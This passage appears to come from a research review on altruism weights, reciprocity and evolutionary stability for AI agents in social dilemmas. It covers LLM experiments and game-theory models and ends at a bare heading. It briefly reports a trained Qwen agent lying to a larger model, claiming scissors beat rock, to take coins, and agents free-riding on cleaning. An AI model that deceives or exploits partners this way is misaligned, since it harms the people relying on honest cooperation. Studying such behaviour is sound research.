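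In their public goods game, each agent keeps one unit or contributes it, and the game doubles the contributions and splits them equally among the group. In a group of four, a contributor loses 0.5 and the others gain 1.5 in total, so contributing is worthwhile if α is above 1/3. The threshold approaches 1/2 in very large groups. An agent with α above the threshold contributes in every round, whatever the others do.

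The Collective strategies were much more conditional than that. In groups of four, Claude's and GPT's were closest to a rule of contributing if at least one other agent had just contributed, and Gemini's were closest to contributing only if all three others had. Welfare therefore collapsed in Claude and GPT groups once the share of Collective strategies fell to about 40%, whereas with agents that always contribute, it would have fallen only in proportion to their share. The word "altruistic" produced strategies closer to reciprocity than to a high α, and how close depended on the model.

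The same prompts led to over-giving in the collective risk game. Every agent receives 2 if at least half the group contributes, and an agent that doesn't contribute keeps an extra 1. Contributions beyond half are wasted. With 64 agents, the total payoff is 160 if exactly 32 contribute, 128 if all do and 64 if none do. Groups did best when about half their strategies were Collective, and adding more of them lowered welfare.

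Game theory predicts some of this waste. In a group of four, a missing contribution can reduce the group's total payoff by 8, while an unnecessary one reduces it by 1. If impartial agents can't agree on who should contribute and each decides at random, they do best when each contributes with a probability of about 77%, although only two contributions are needed. With 64 agents, the best probability is about 63%. But these agents played 20 rounds and saw how many had contributed in the previous one. After a round with 50 contributors, each contributor could have dropped out with some small probability until the number approached 32. The Collective strategies were instead closest to always contributing, which suggests that the models often treated altruism as contributing, whether or not it helped anyone.

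In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) used models' choices to infer the preference weights that a prompt produces. They gave Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B 24 personas each and had them play three social dilemmas against scripted partners whose rules the prompt disclosed. The personas ranged from selfish through impartial to selfless, and also varied in how much they cared about equality and the environment.

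An agent may contribute little because it gives others a low weight, looks only one round ahead or chooses at random. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated the weights together with how much the agent discounts the future, how strongly it tends to repeat its own choices and how often it chooses at random. The personas shifted the agents' priorities in the intended direction, but the inferred weights differed between models and between games.

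They also estimated weights from standard tests, such as dividing money between oneself and another person, but these weights did not consistently predict how the models played the dilemmas. Weights estimated from one dilemma helped predict choices in another. A developer should therefore measure an agent's effective α in games that resemble the intended use, since a model that divides money generously may still take too much from a commons.

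### Starving beside a well-stocked lake

Altruistic agents can also hold back too much. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), ten villagers fish from a lake that holds up to 300 fish. Each chooses a fishing effort between 0 and 1, eats a fixed amount every round and starves if its own stock of fish falls below zero. The villagers can also fine each other and vote on a shared rule. They aren't told how fast the fish breed, so they must learn from experience how much they can take.

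Each villager began with a short personal norm, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" for an altruist or "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant" for a selfish villager. Groups were all altruistic, all selfish or half and half. Gupta and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, with ten runs per condition and a limit of 50 rounds. They measured survival time until the fish ran out or the first villager starved.

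They compared the models with simple rule-based villagers, defining altruism as an initial effort of 0.2 to 0.5 and selfishness as one of 0.7 to 1.

| Villagers | Poor lake (fish breed slowly) | Rich lake (fish breed quickly) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Altruistic groups last longest | Mixed groups last longest, and selfish groups outlast altruistic ones |
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | Altruistic starts last longer | About 30 rounds, whatever the start |
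| DeepSeek-R1 | Altruistic starts last longer | Often close to 50 rounds, especially from selfish starts |
| Smaller models | Early collapse, whatever the start | Selfish starts often last longer, and some altruistic groups starve |

The lake's growth formula shows why restraint helps in one case and is fatal in the other. The poor lake can sustain a catch of at most 15 fish a round, or 1.5 per villager, and the rich lake 45, or 4.5 per villager. The fish population doesn't grow when the lake is full, so leaving fish in it beyond a certain point benefits nobody, now or later.

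An impartial villager that understood this would fish more. The starvation therefore results from misreading the situation, not from a high α or a coordination failure. The wording of the norms made this mistake easy, because phrases such as "Fish moderately" prescribe an action, whereas an altruism weight would prescribe a goal. The rule-based altruists have the same flaw, since they are defined by low effort and give no weight to anyone's welfare. The baseline shows that low harvests are harmful in a rich lake, but it doesn't show that caring about others is harmful.

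DeepSeek-R1 seems to have done better because it kept adjusting. In the group rules that Gupta and colleagues print for the rich lake, both DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o first proposed full effort. GPT-4o villagers later settled on 0.6 or lower and stayed there. DeepSeek-R1 villagers also came down to 0.6, but after round 40 they cautiously allowed up to 0.65 and proposed support for villagers at risk of starving. The prompts asked for a single number without an explanation, which may have put models that don't reason before answering at a disadvantage.

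The starting norms mattered less than the choice of model. In the rich lake, the model accounted for 28% of the variation in survival time and the initial mix of altruists for 2%. Mixed groups had an advantage among rule-based villagers, who copied the strategies of successful neighbours, but not among language models. The language models only read about their neighbours' results, and many stayed close to the norm they started with.

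### Crowded neighbourhoods and empty ones

Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, put 225 agents in a city of nine blocks, each with room for 50. An agent's utility peaks at 1 when its block has 25 residents, and falls by 0.04 for each resident fewer or 0.02 for each resident more. The researchers prompted agents to consider both their own utility and the city's total, without saying how much each should count. Agents could move between blocks until nearly all had stopped moving.

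The table shows total utility as a share of the optimum. (Li and colleagues call this the price of anarchy, but it describes the outcome reached and not the worst equilibrium.)

| Model | Without a message board | With a message board |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 0.856 | 0.934 |
| o3-mini | 0.856 | 0.857 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.935 | 0.944 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.000 | 1.000 |

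The paper concludes that the models are either "Adaptive Egoists" (the first three rows) or "Altruistic Optimizers" (the last row). Without the board, 54% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's moves and 52% of DeepSeek-R1's raised the city's total but did not benefit the mover, compared with none of o3-mini's.

The optimum, with 25 agents in every block, is an equilibrium even for selfish agents, because any agent that moved would make its new block slightly too full. o1-mini and o3-mini seem to have failed to coordinate. A score of 0.856 is almost exactly what results if seven blocks hold about 32 agents each and two are empty. An agent has little incentive to be the first to move into an empty block, because its utility there would be only 0.04.

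Selfish moves lead there because agents prefer slightly crowded blocks to slightly empty ones. An agent in a block of 20 has a utility of 0.80 and can get 0.88 by joining a block of 30, so the smaller block shrinks further. An altruist with α above about 0.04 would instead move from the block of 30 to the block of 20, because it would lose 0.06 while the others gained 1.38 in total.

Altruism thus lets agents reach the good equilibrium from more starting points, as in a Stag Hunt. A selfish agent in a block of 32 would move to an abandoned block only once at least 21 others lived there, but an impartial agent would move once three did. Even impartial agents would not move into an empty block alone.

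The experiment can't distinguish a slightly altruistic model from an impartial one, because a weight of 0.05 is enough for many of the moves that matter. The percentages may also be based on very few decisions. For example, Gemini's figures match 7 altruistic moves out of 13.

The message board's effect on o1-mini may have come more from coordination than from altruism. Altruistic moves by o1-mini rose only from 0.3% to 2.7% with the board. The most popular message was a request for everyone to stay where they were. If agents started in randomly drawn blocks, the city would have scored about 0.90 on average before anyone moved, so staying put would have been better than the selfish moves agents made without the board.

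### Fine-tuning on an altruistic reward

Fine-tuning comes closest to setting an agent's α directly. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. One of their rewards was the sum of both players' payoffs, which corresponds to α = 1. The model learned to cooperate and kept cooperating in other games regardless of the payoffs, even when both players would have earned more by defecting.

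An impartial agent would have defected in those games. The training reward favoured the highest total, but cooperating always produces the highest total in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so the model could earn the reward without learning to compare totals. A developer could reduce this risk by including training games in which the action that looks cooperative lowers the total.

The 2025 paper *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* describes how to calculate the best choices for a selfish agent and for a *homo moralis* in a Prisoner's Dilemma where one player moves first, and then fine-tune GPT-4o to imitate one or the other. In economics, *homo moralis* is an agent that gives some weight, κ, to what it would earn if everyone acted as it does. The training examples also assume fixed beliefs about the other player, so fine-tuning can instil those beliefs along with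 the preferences.

This kind of morality affects the two purchasing agents differently from altruism. Suppose both are on cluster B, paying $9 each. A *homo moralis* considering a switch to A would pay $10 if it switched alone and $5 if both switched, so it counts the cost as (1 − κ) × 10 + κ × 5. It leaves B when κ is above 0.2, because this cost is then below $9, whereas raising α makes an altruist more reluctant to leave.

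Whether such training carries over to unfamiliar situations is less clear. *MoralReason* (2025) criticises Tennant and colleagues' evidence because the test games closely resembled the training games. *Pedagogical Games* reports that fine-tuning on purely numerical games with moral rewards reduced harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments by up to 35%. However, this worked only with repeated public goods games, not two-player games of reciprocity, and only when the difficulty of the environment suited the model's ability.

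Developers can also fine-tune models to reciprocate, using methods such as Advantage Alignment, or train one agent in the hope that others will follow it. Zheng, Hsing and colleagues take the second approach in *Alignment Propagation*, where a single cooperative "seed" agent interacts with untrained agents.

### Do stronger reasoners free-ride more?

A model that reasons well should be less likely to take too little from a plentiful shared resource, but it may also be quicker to notice that free-riding earns it more. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a public goods game with seven agents and 15 rounds. Every round, each agent received 20 tokens, and the game multiplied contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally. Agents could also choose to join a group whose members could reward and fine one another. The prompts gave the agents no goal,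 so the results reflect the models' default behaviour.

| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Share contributing 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

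The reasoning models, in the lower five rows, contributed less. o1-mini's explanations included the standard argument that an agent earns most by contributing nothing. This is correct for a selfish agent, and in a group of all seven, contributing becomes worthwhile only when α reaches about 0.56. These models understood the game, and their low contributions result from the incentive conflict that game theory predicts.

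But the results don't show that reasoning itself causes free-riding. All five reasoning entries are OpenAI models, and o3-mini contributed more on average when it reasoned for longer. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also reason before answering, and both reached the optimum in Li and colleagues' city, where o1-mini and o3-mini did not. A developer's training choices may matter more than reasoning ability. This would fit the main finding of *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) that, across 38 games, models from different providers and generations differ in how much they cooperate.

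Most of these models are now several generations old. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna, in versions of Cleanup and Harvest with hidden rules. In Cleanup, for example, agents had to discover which pairs of tools removed which kinds of waste. Five copies of one model played as a team on the same map five times, keeping notes between trials. Nobody asked the agents to be altruistic, and each saw only its own score.

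Claude Opus 5.5 earned the most in both games and shared the cleaning most widely. But with nearly every model, fewer agents cleaned as the trials went on. Some were free-riding, writing in their notes that they could leave the cleaning to others. Guo and colleagues suggest that a misunderstanding also contributed. Agents that saw only their own apples may have attributed their success to harvesting when it depended on the cleaning.

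In Harvest, every team ate its last apple before the trial ended. The Claude Opus 5.5 agents worked out that they should let apples regrow, and their orchards lasted much longer than other teams' orchards. But from the third trial on, almost all of them concluded that holding back was pointless because their teammates would take the apples. Their teammates were copies of the same model, so each agent's pessimism helped make the others' pessimism correct. The same fear that others won't cooperate keeps agents foraging in a Stag Hunt, and better reasoning about the game doesn't remove it.

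Guo and colleagues also put five different models in one team. In Cleanup, Claude Opus 5.5 did a growing share of the cleaning and noted that another agent never cleaned. The team collected more apples than any single-model team except the all-Claude one, but Claude earned far less than it had among copies of itself. In Harvest, Claude stopped holding back and earned about as much as the other models. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites earlier studies with a similar result, in which ethical constraints encouraged language models to cooperate but also made them easier for selfish agents to exploit.

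## Repeated interaction, punishment and conditional cooperation

An agent that always cooperates gives a selfish partner no reason to cooperate back. If the same two agents keep meeting, each can make its cooperation depend on how the other has behaved, and then even selfish agents may do best by cooperating. Altruism makes defecting less tempting, but it can also make the threat of punishment less credible.

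The simplest threat is grim trigger, a strategy of cooperating until someone defects and then defecting forever. Whether it deters an agent depends on the agent's patience δ, the value it puts on a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. (δ can also include the chance that there is a next round.) Suppose an agent gains g by defecting once and then loses l in every later round. Those losses are worth l · (δ + δ² + …) = l · δ/(1 − δ) to it today, so defecting doesn't pay as long as

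δ ≥ g/(g + l).

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a selfish agent gains 5 − 3 = 2 by defecting and then loses 3 − 1 = 2 a round, so it needs a patience of 0.5. With an altruism weight α, mutual cooperation has a perceived payoff of 3 + 3α, defecting on a cooperator 5, and mutual defection 1 + α. The gain becomes 2 − 3α and the loss 2 + 2α, which gives

δ ≥ (2 − 3α)/(4 − α).

With a little altruism (α = 0.2), the gain falls to 1.4 and the loss rises to 2.4, so the patience needed drops to about 0.37. The loss rises because the agent also counts what its partner loses in the punishment phase.

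### Punishments that altruists will carry out

Above α = 1/4, the fear threshold of this game, an agent facing a defector would rather cooperate, so the threat to defect forever isn't credible. Alger and Weibull (2017), in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, analyze the same game with every payoff doubled and conclude that grim trigger can't sustain cooperation between α = 1/4 and α = 2/3, however patient the agents are. Above 2/3, agents can sustain cooperation without any threat.

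They do not consider other punishments, some of which work. Between the two thresholds the perceived game is Chicken, and agents can credibly threaten to move to any of its equilibria. This could be the mixed equilibrium, in which both agents randomise, or a pure one, in which the offender cooperates from then on while its partner defects. The table shows how patient agents must be for each threat to work.

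| Altruism weight α | Both defect | Both randomise | Offender cooperates, partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | – | – |
| 0.2 | 0.37 | – | – |
| 0.3 | not credible | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | not credible | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | not credible | 0.47 | 0.10 |

Cooperation is still possible if a designer raises α past 1/4, but the agents need a different punishment. The punishment in the last column requires the least patience, but the agents have to agree on who defected first, and a single misread move could leave one customer earning nothing permanently. Randomising avoids that problem, but it becomes a milder punishment as α rises, because altruists who randomise cooperate more often.

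This problem doesn't arise in the 4, 3, 2, 0 game, where fear is larger than greed. As the weight increases, mutual defection remains a credible threat well past the point where agents no longer need a threat to cooperate. A weight of 0.2 halves the patience required for cooperation, from 0.5 to 0.25.

### Bernheim and Stark's objection

Bernheim and Stark (1988), in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, argued that altruists have trouble enforcing agreements because they are reluctant to punish betrayal. In their example, which Alger and Weibull reconstruct, two agents each own one unit of a good, keep part of it and give the rest to the other. An agent's material payoff is the fourth root of the product of the amount it keeps and the amount it receives, and it can keep at most 99%. The best symmetric outcome is for both to keep half, which gives each about 0.707. The threatened punishment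 for betrayal is to return forever to what the agents would do in a single round.

| Altruism weight α | Share kept in a single round | Material payoff in a single round | Patience needed to sustain an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 0.315 | 0.25 |
| 1/9 | 90% | 0.548 | 0.33 |
| 1/2 | 67% | 0.687 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 53% | 0.707 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.707 | 0 |

Selfish agents that fall out lose more than half their payoff. Agents with α = 1/9 still give each other a tenth of their goods after a betrayal, so they have less to fear from one. The patience they need rises by about a third. (Alger and Weibull put the increase at 40%, but their own formula gives 33%.)

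This is the opposite of what a small weight did in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game an agent has only two actions, and if α is below the fear threshold, the punisher defects just as a selfish agent would. Punishment therefore lowers the punished agent's material payoff by as much as before, while the temptation to defect shrinks. In the sharing game, agents can adjust their actions by degrees, so any noticeable altruism improves the single-round outcome and weakens the threat of returning to it.

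Altruism weakens the threat of punishment, but it also reduces the temptation to cheat. *Can Altruism Hinder Cooperation?* (Nakao, 2008) shows that cooperation becomes harder to sustain exactly when altruism shrinks the loss from punishment by a larger percentage than it shrinks the gain from cheating. In the sharing game, raising α from 0 to 1/9 cuts the gain by about a third and the loss by more than half.

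Nakao's model shows that either effect can be the stronger one. Two agents give each other gifts, and a gift of size a costs the giver c(a). In a single round, an agent with altruism α gives until the marginal cost of its gift reaches α. If the cost is a², agents with α = 0.1 give a tenth of the efficient amount, so they can still punish by giving very little. The patience needed to sustain efficient gifts is 1/(2 + α), which falls steadily as α rises. If the cost is a⁴, small gifts cost so little that the same agents give 46% of the efficient amount even while punishing. The patience needed then rises from 0.25 for selfish agents to about 0.37 when α is between 0.2 and 0.3, and falls slightly at higher α. With this cost, cooperation is hardest to sustain at middling levels of altruism, because agents punish only weakly but are still tempted to cheat.

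In the sharing game, this lowers payoffs only slightly. Suppose δ is 0.3, which is high enough for selfish agents to sustain an even split but not for agents with α = 1/9. The altruistic agents can still sustain a split in which each keeps 55%, for a material payoff of 0.705 instead of 0.707. The harm is serious only if the agents treat cooperation as all or nothing, and even then more altruistic agents lose less, because their payoff without cooperation is higher.

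Nakao cites some evidence of the effect in people, from research on group lending in Thailand. Borrowers in a group are liable for one another's debts, and groups with closer ties had worse repayment records. Close ties may affect repayment in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

*Socially Optimal Altruism in a Game of Sequential Punishment* (Povey, 2020) models islanders who finish their beers one at a time. Each either walks to the bin or throws the bottle into a neighbour's garden. Throwing it lowers the neighbour's payoff by 1 and saves the thrower a walk worth between 0 and 1. The islanders can keep the island clean by threatening to throw later bottles into the garden of anyone who litters.

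Altruism weakens this threat in two ways. Islanders with α = 0.9 don't want to throw a bottle, even at an offender, unless their own walk would be more than 0.9 times as bad as the harm the bottle does, so someone must threaten the reluctant punishers too. Punishment also hurts an altruistic offender less if others gain from it, here by saving themselves a walk. Povey proves under fairly general conditions that sufficiently high altruism makes a litter-free island impossible. Exact impartiality (α = 1) avoids the problem because no walk is worse than the harm a bottle does, but a weight slightly below 1 leaves some temptation to litter and very little deterrence.

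These arguments assume that agents decide afresh whether to punish. An AI agent whose policy is fixed after training will carry out the response it learned, even if punishing lowers its perceived payoff at that moment. Softness would then matter mainly during training, when the reward determines whether the agent learns to punish. Learners also usually train with a discount factor well above 0.5, so impatience rarely prevents cooperation. A bigger obstacle is that always defecting remains an equilibrium of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and ordinary learners tend to end up there.

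### Reciprocity in learning agents

Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, deters defection in a way that an unconditional prosocial term does not. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, an agent with α above 2/3 cooperates every time. Over 100 rounds against a constant defector, it earns nothing and the defector earns 500. Against the same defector, tit-for-tat earns 99 and the defector earns 104. A partner that always cooperated would earn 300 against either agent, so a selfish learner has reason to exploit the prosocial agent but cooperate with tit-for-tat.

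Copying a partner's last move is easy when the moves are labelled "cooperate" and "defect". In a game like Harvest, an agent has to judge whether a long series of steps amounts to cooperation. *Maintaining Cooperation in Complex Social Dilemmas Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) addresses this by training one policy to maximise both agents' joint payoff and another to maximise the agent's own. The agent starts with the cooperative policy and estimates how much its partner has gained by departing from cooperation. Once that gain passes a limit, the agent switches to the selfish policy for long enough to cancel it, then returns to cooperating. The agent thus learns to cooperate from a prosocial reward, but follows a separate rule for when to do so.

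Other researchers try to make reciprocity emerge from the learning process itself. With LOLA, which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, an agent accounts for how its actions will change what its partner learns. LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but the computation the method requires grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models.

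Advantage Alignment, published by Duque and colleagues in 2025, is much cheaper. An action's advantage is how much better an agent does after taking it than it would on average. Ordinary policy-gradient training makes an action more likely in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A¹. Advantage Alignment also counts the partner's advantage, A², so that the action at step t gets the weight

A¹ₜ + βγ · (Σₖ₍ₖ﹤ₜ₎ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ) · A²ₜ,

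where γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the added term. The sum in brackets measures how well the agent itself has been doing lately.

Training on the sum of both agents' rewards would replace the coefficient of A²ₜ with a constant 1. Advantage Alignment in effect uses an altruism weight that depends on recent history. Training reinforces actions that help the partner if the agent has been doing well, but if it has been doing badly, the weight turns negative and training reinforces actions that hurt the partner. The agent learns to reciprocate without being told which actions count as cooperation.

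### Teaching language models to reciprocate

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, adapted Advantage Alignment to language models and tested it in three repeated two-player games. One was the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the actions renamed A and B so that the models couldn't just recall the right answer. In another, Split No-Comm, the agents divide hats, books and balls. Each agent may value an item at 1 or 10, and both agents see the values. If they claim more items than are available, each receives a share proportional to its claim.

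Trust-and-Split adds conversation and a reason to lie. Each agent gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the one with the winning hand values each coin at 10 while the other values it at 1. Each agent sends one message and then claims coins. They do best over time by telling the truth and letting whoever values the coins more take them all. Both hands are revealed at the end of each round, so agents can detect a lie and respond to it in later rounds.

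Plain reinforcement learning, with each agent trained on its own reward, led to greedy play in all three games and in every model family tested (Qwen, Llama and Gemma). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all the models started out fairly cooperative but stopped cooperating during training. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents reported their hands honestly but then claimed all the coins.

For Advantage Alignment, Piche and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, eight times in each game. They made two changes to keep training stable. They estimated an action's advantage by comparing games that began from the same random seed, so differences in reward came from the agents' choices rather than chance. They also had each agent play some games against earlier versions of itself. The table shows average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split.

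| Training | Reward with its own kind | Reward against greedy agents | What the greedy agents earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only (greedy) | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of both rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained on the summed reward (α = 1) did best when paired with each other and worst when paired with greedy agents. The reciprocators lost little to greedy agents and gave their partners an incentive to cooperate, since unconditional cooperators earned 37.1 against them and greedy agents earned 30.0.

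The results in Split No-Comm were similar. Reciprocators earned 109.8 with each other, about 86% of the maximum, while greedy pairs earned 82.5. Against greedy agents, reciprocators earned 82.0 and their opponents earned 86.5, whereas unconditional cooperators earned 68.3 and their opponents earned 141.7. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, reciprocators cooperated with each other and lost only the first round to a constant defector.

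A more demanding test is whether a new agent can learn to exploit a fixed one. Piche and colleagues trained a selfish Qwen agent against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to exploit the larger one, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock and that it therefore deserved the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B went along with this. When they trained the same kind of agent against a fixed reciprocator, it learned to cooperate.

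Without the added term (β = 0), every run ended in greedy play. Instructions were not a good substitute for it. A model prompted to play tit-for-tat did so in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did not cooperate robustly in the other two games.

The method is not yet dependable, however. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, and when Piche and colleagues tried a different model, Olmo 3 7B, with the same settings, all three runs broke down into malformed text. All the games had only two players. The agent also needs access to its partner's rewards during training, though not afterwards. This is no problem for a developer training copies of its own agent, but it would be if rivals had to share their rewards.

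The reciprocators take a little more than their share from partners that never retaliate, since those partners give them no reason to stop. They earned 44.9 against the unconditional cooperators' 37.1 in Trust-and-Split, and 134 against 102.7 in Split No-Comm.

For a developer who cares only about its own agent's earnings, the choice depends on how many partners are greedy. If the rest are of the agent's own kind, then by the Trust-and-Split figures, training on the sum earns more than training reciprocators until nearly half the partners are greedy. That threshold is high largely because some reciprocator runs failed. The reciprocators' average of 41.6 and its spread are what one would expect if two runs earned the greedy payoff and the other six about 46. A developer that discarded the failed runs would do better with reciprocators once about 30% of partners were greedy.

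### When a fixed prosocial term is enough

Reciprocity can't work if agents meet only once or can't recognise each other. The vehicles crossing the river can't punish drivers who were inconsiderate yesterday, but an altruistic term in their reward can still change which road they take.

An agent with a fixed prosocial reward also doesn't need to judge its partner. Peysakhovich and Lerer point out that in a Stag Hunt, letting agents respond to past behaviour creates no better equilibrium, because hunting together is already an equilibrium in a single round. The agents only need to be steered towards it, and a prosocial reward can do this without a model of the partner.

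Conditional cooperation also has drawbacks. If one of two tit-for-tat agents defects by mistake, they take turns exploiting each other and average 2.5 a round instead of 3 until one of them makes another mistake. Under grim trigger, they each earn 1 a round from then on. Two agents with α above 2/3 go back to cooperating. In larger groups, an agent that stops cooperating to punish one member also hurts the innocent ones, unless it can target the offender, as with the fines in Harvest.

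None of this protects a fixed altruist from a partner that defects in every encounter. Any altruism weight high enough to make an agent cooperate with a defector lets the defector exploit it. A low weight is safer. At α = 0.2 in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, an agent still defects against a defector, and it needs less patience than a selfish agent to sustain cooperation by grim trigger. In a single encounter, however, that weight does not change the agent's behavior.

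## Whether altruistic preferences survive among selfish rivals

Developers watch what agents earn, copy the rewards that produced the best results and drop the others. Customers also switch to agents that get them better deals. If this continues for long enough, a prosocial reward survives only when the agents trained on it earn at least as much material payoff as their rivals. That looks unlikely at first, because only selfish agents try to maximise their own material payoff, which determines which rewards spread.

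Economists study this question with the indirect evolutionary approach, which Güth and Yaari proposed in 1992. *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (Alger and Weibull, 2018) surveys the research that followed. In the short run, agents in these models keep their preferences and play an equilibrium of the game with perceived payoffs. In the long run, the preferences that earn the highest material payoff become more common. A preference is evolutionarily stable if, once almost everyone has it, agents with any rare alternative earn a lower material payoff.

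### An altruist that earns more than selfish agents

Altruism can pay if other agents know about it and adjust. Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, studied two agents that choose efforts x and y. The agent that chooses x has a material payoff of

x(ky + m − x),

where m is a positive constant and k, between −1 and 1, measures how much the partner's effort adds to the return on one's own. Each agent knows the other's altruism weight.

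An agent with weight α perceives x(ky + m − x) + α · y(kx + m − y). Its best effort makes the derivative with respect to x zero:

ky + m − 2x + αky = 0, or x = [m + (1 + α)ky]/2.

If k is positive, a more altruistic agent works harder, and a partner that knows this works harder too. To find the stable weight, take two agents with the same α and change one agent's weight slightly, so that its effort rises by a small amount d. The extra effort changes its own material payoff by (ky + m − 2x) · d, which equals −αky · d by the condition above. This is a loss for an altruist but zero for a selfish agent, whose effort already maximized its own payoff. The partner raises its effort by (1 + α)k/2 · d, and each unit of that increase adds kx to the first agent's material payoff.

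At the stable weight, the loss and the gain cancel. The two efforts are equal, so x and y drop out:

α = (1 + α)k/2, or α = k/(2 − k).

With k = 0.5 and m = 1, the stable weight is 1/3. Two agents with this weight each earn 0.469, compared with 0.444 for two selfish agents and 0.5, the optimum, for two impartial agents. The table shows what an agent earns against each kind of partner.

| Agent's own weight | Selfish partner | Partner with α = 1/3 | Impartial partner |
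|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.444 | 0.465 | 0.510 |
| **1/3** | 0.446 | 0.469 | 0.520 |
| **1** | 0.429 | 0.450 | 0.500 |

Agents with an altruism weight of 1/3 earn the most in every column. Impartial agents do best as a group, but a less altruistic agent does even better among them, so selection reduces their altruism until the weight reaches 1/3.

An altruist with weight 1/3 earns less than a selfish partner (0.446 against 0.465). It can still spread in a large population, because most selfish agents meet each other and earn only 0.444. In a small population, meeting the altruist raises the selfish agents' average more, so a single altruist with this weight beats that average only if there are at least 13 agents in all. In a market with two agents, a developer who compared its agent's earnings before and after adding the altruistic reward would keep it, while an observer who compared the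 two agents would copy the selfish one.

### When selection favours spite

Bester and Güth did not allow negative weights, so they found selfishness to be stable when k is negative. *Is altruism evolutionarily stable? And envy and malevolence?* (Bolle, 2000) and Possajennikov (2000) removed this restriction. The formula k/(2 − k) then also holds for negative k, and at k = −0.5 it gives a weight of −0.2, which is spite.

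Effort by one agent now makes the other want to do less. A spiteful agent works harder than a selfish one because it doesn't mind harming its partner, and the partner does less in response. Against a selfish partner, a spiteful agent earns 0.1607, while a selfish one earns 0.16. If both are spiteful, each earns only 0.156, but an agent that switched back to selfishness would earn slightly less, so the choice of reward is itself a Prisoner's Dilemma between developers.

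Alger and Weibull give a more general rule for agents that know each other's weights and meet at random in a large population. Selection favours altruism if one agent doing more makes the other want to do more (strategic complements), and spite if it makes the other want to do less (strategic substitutes). Selfishness is stable if neither agent's action affects how much the other wants to do. Alger and Weibull suggest that hunting big game, which takes teamwork, may have favoured more altruism among early humans than gathering scarce food, where one person's effort leaves less for others.

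### Choosing an agent's objective to influence a rival

A developer can also choose the altruism weight directly, without selection. If it cares only about its own agent's earnings and knows that rivals can see the reward, it will choose the weight by the calculation above. If two such developers choose at the same time, both settle on k/(2 − k). Economists call this strategic delegation, in which a principal gains by giving its agent a different objective from its own.

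The standard example comes from Fershtman and Judd (1987), who studied firm owners who pay managers partly for profit and partly for sales. Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of 10 minus their combined output, and each unit costs 4 to make. If both managers maximise profit, each firm makes 2 units and earns 4. If one owner instead tells its manager to maximise 62.5% of profit plus 37.5% of sales revenue, that manager makes 3 units and the rival cuts its output to 1.5. The first firm's profit rises to 4.5, while the rival's falls to 2.25.

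The rival's owner can do the same. In equilibrium, both owners put a weight of 70% on profit, both firms make 2.4 units, and each earns only 2.88. Buyers, who aren't players in this game, benefit because the price falls from 6 to 5.2. Outputs here are strategic substitutes, as efforts are when k is negative, so delegation makes the agents more aggressive and the owners poorer. In a game with strategic complements, self-interested owners would make their agents more considerate.

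The advantage comes from commitment, and altruism is only one way to commit. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, add agents that always take the same action, regardless of whom they meet. In the effort game with k = 0.5, an agent with a fixed effort of 0.75 earns 0.469 among agents with α = 1/3, exactly as much as they do, so selection no longer favors the altruists over it. A population of agents with effort fixed at the selfish level of 2/3 can also persist.

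DiGiovanni and colleagues then penalize agents for complexity. In a single game, a fixed action is simpler than working out an equilibrium, and the only stable strategy is to always play the selfish equilibrium action. Across many games, a fixed-action agent needs a separate number for each game, while an altruist can use one weight for all. When the penalty for game-specific numbers was high enough, their simulated populations returned to altruism or spite. An agent that handles many kinds of negotiation is closer to the many-game case than one built for a single auction.

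### When nobody can see the reward

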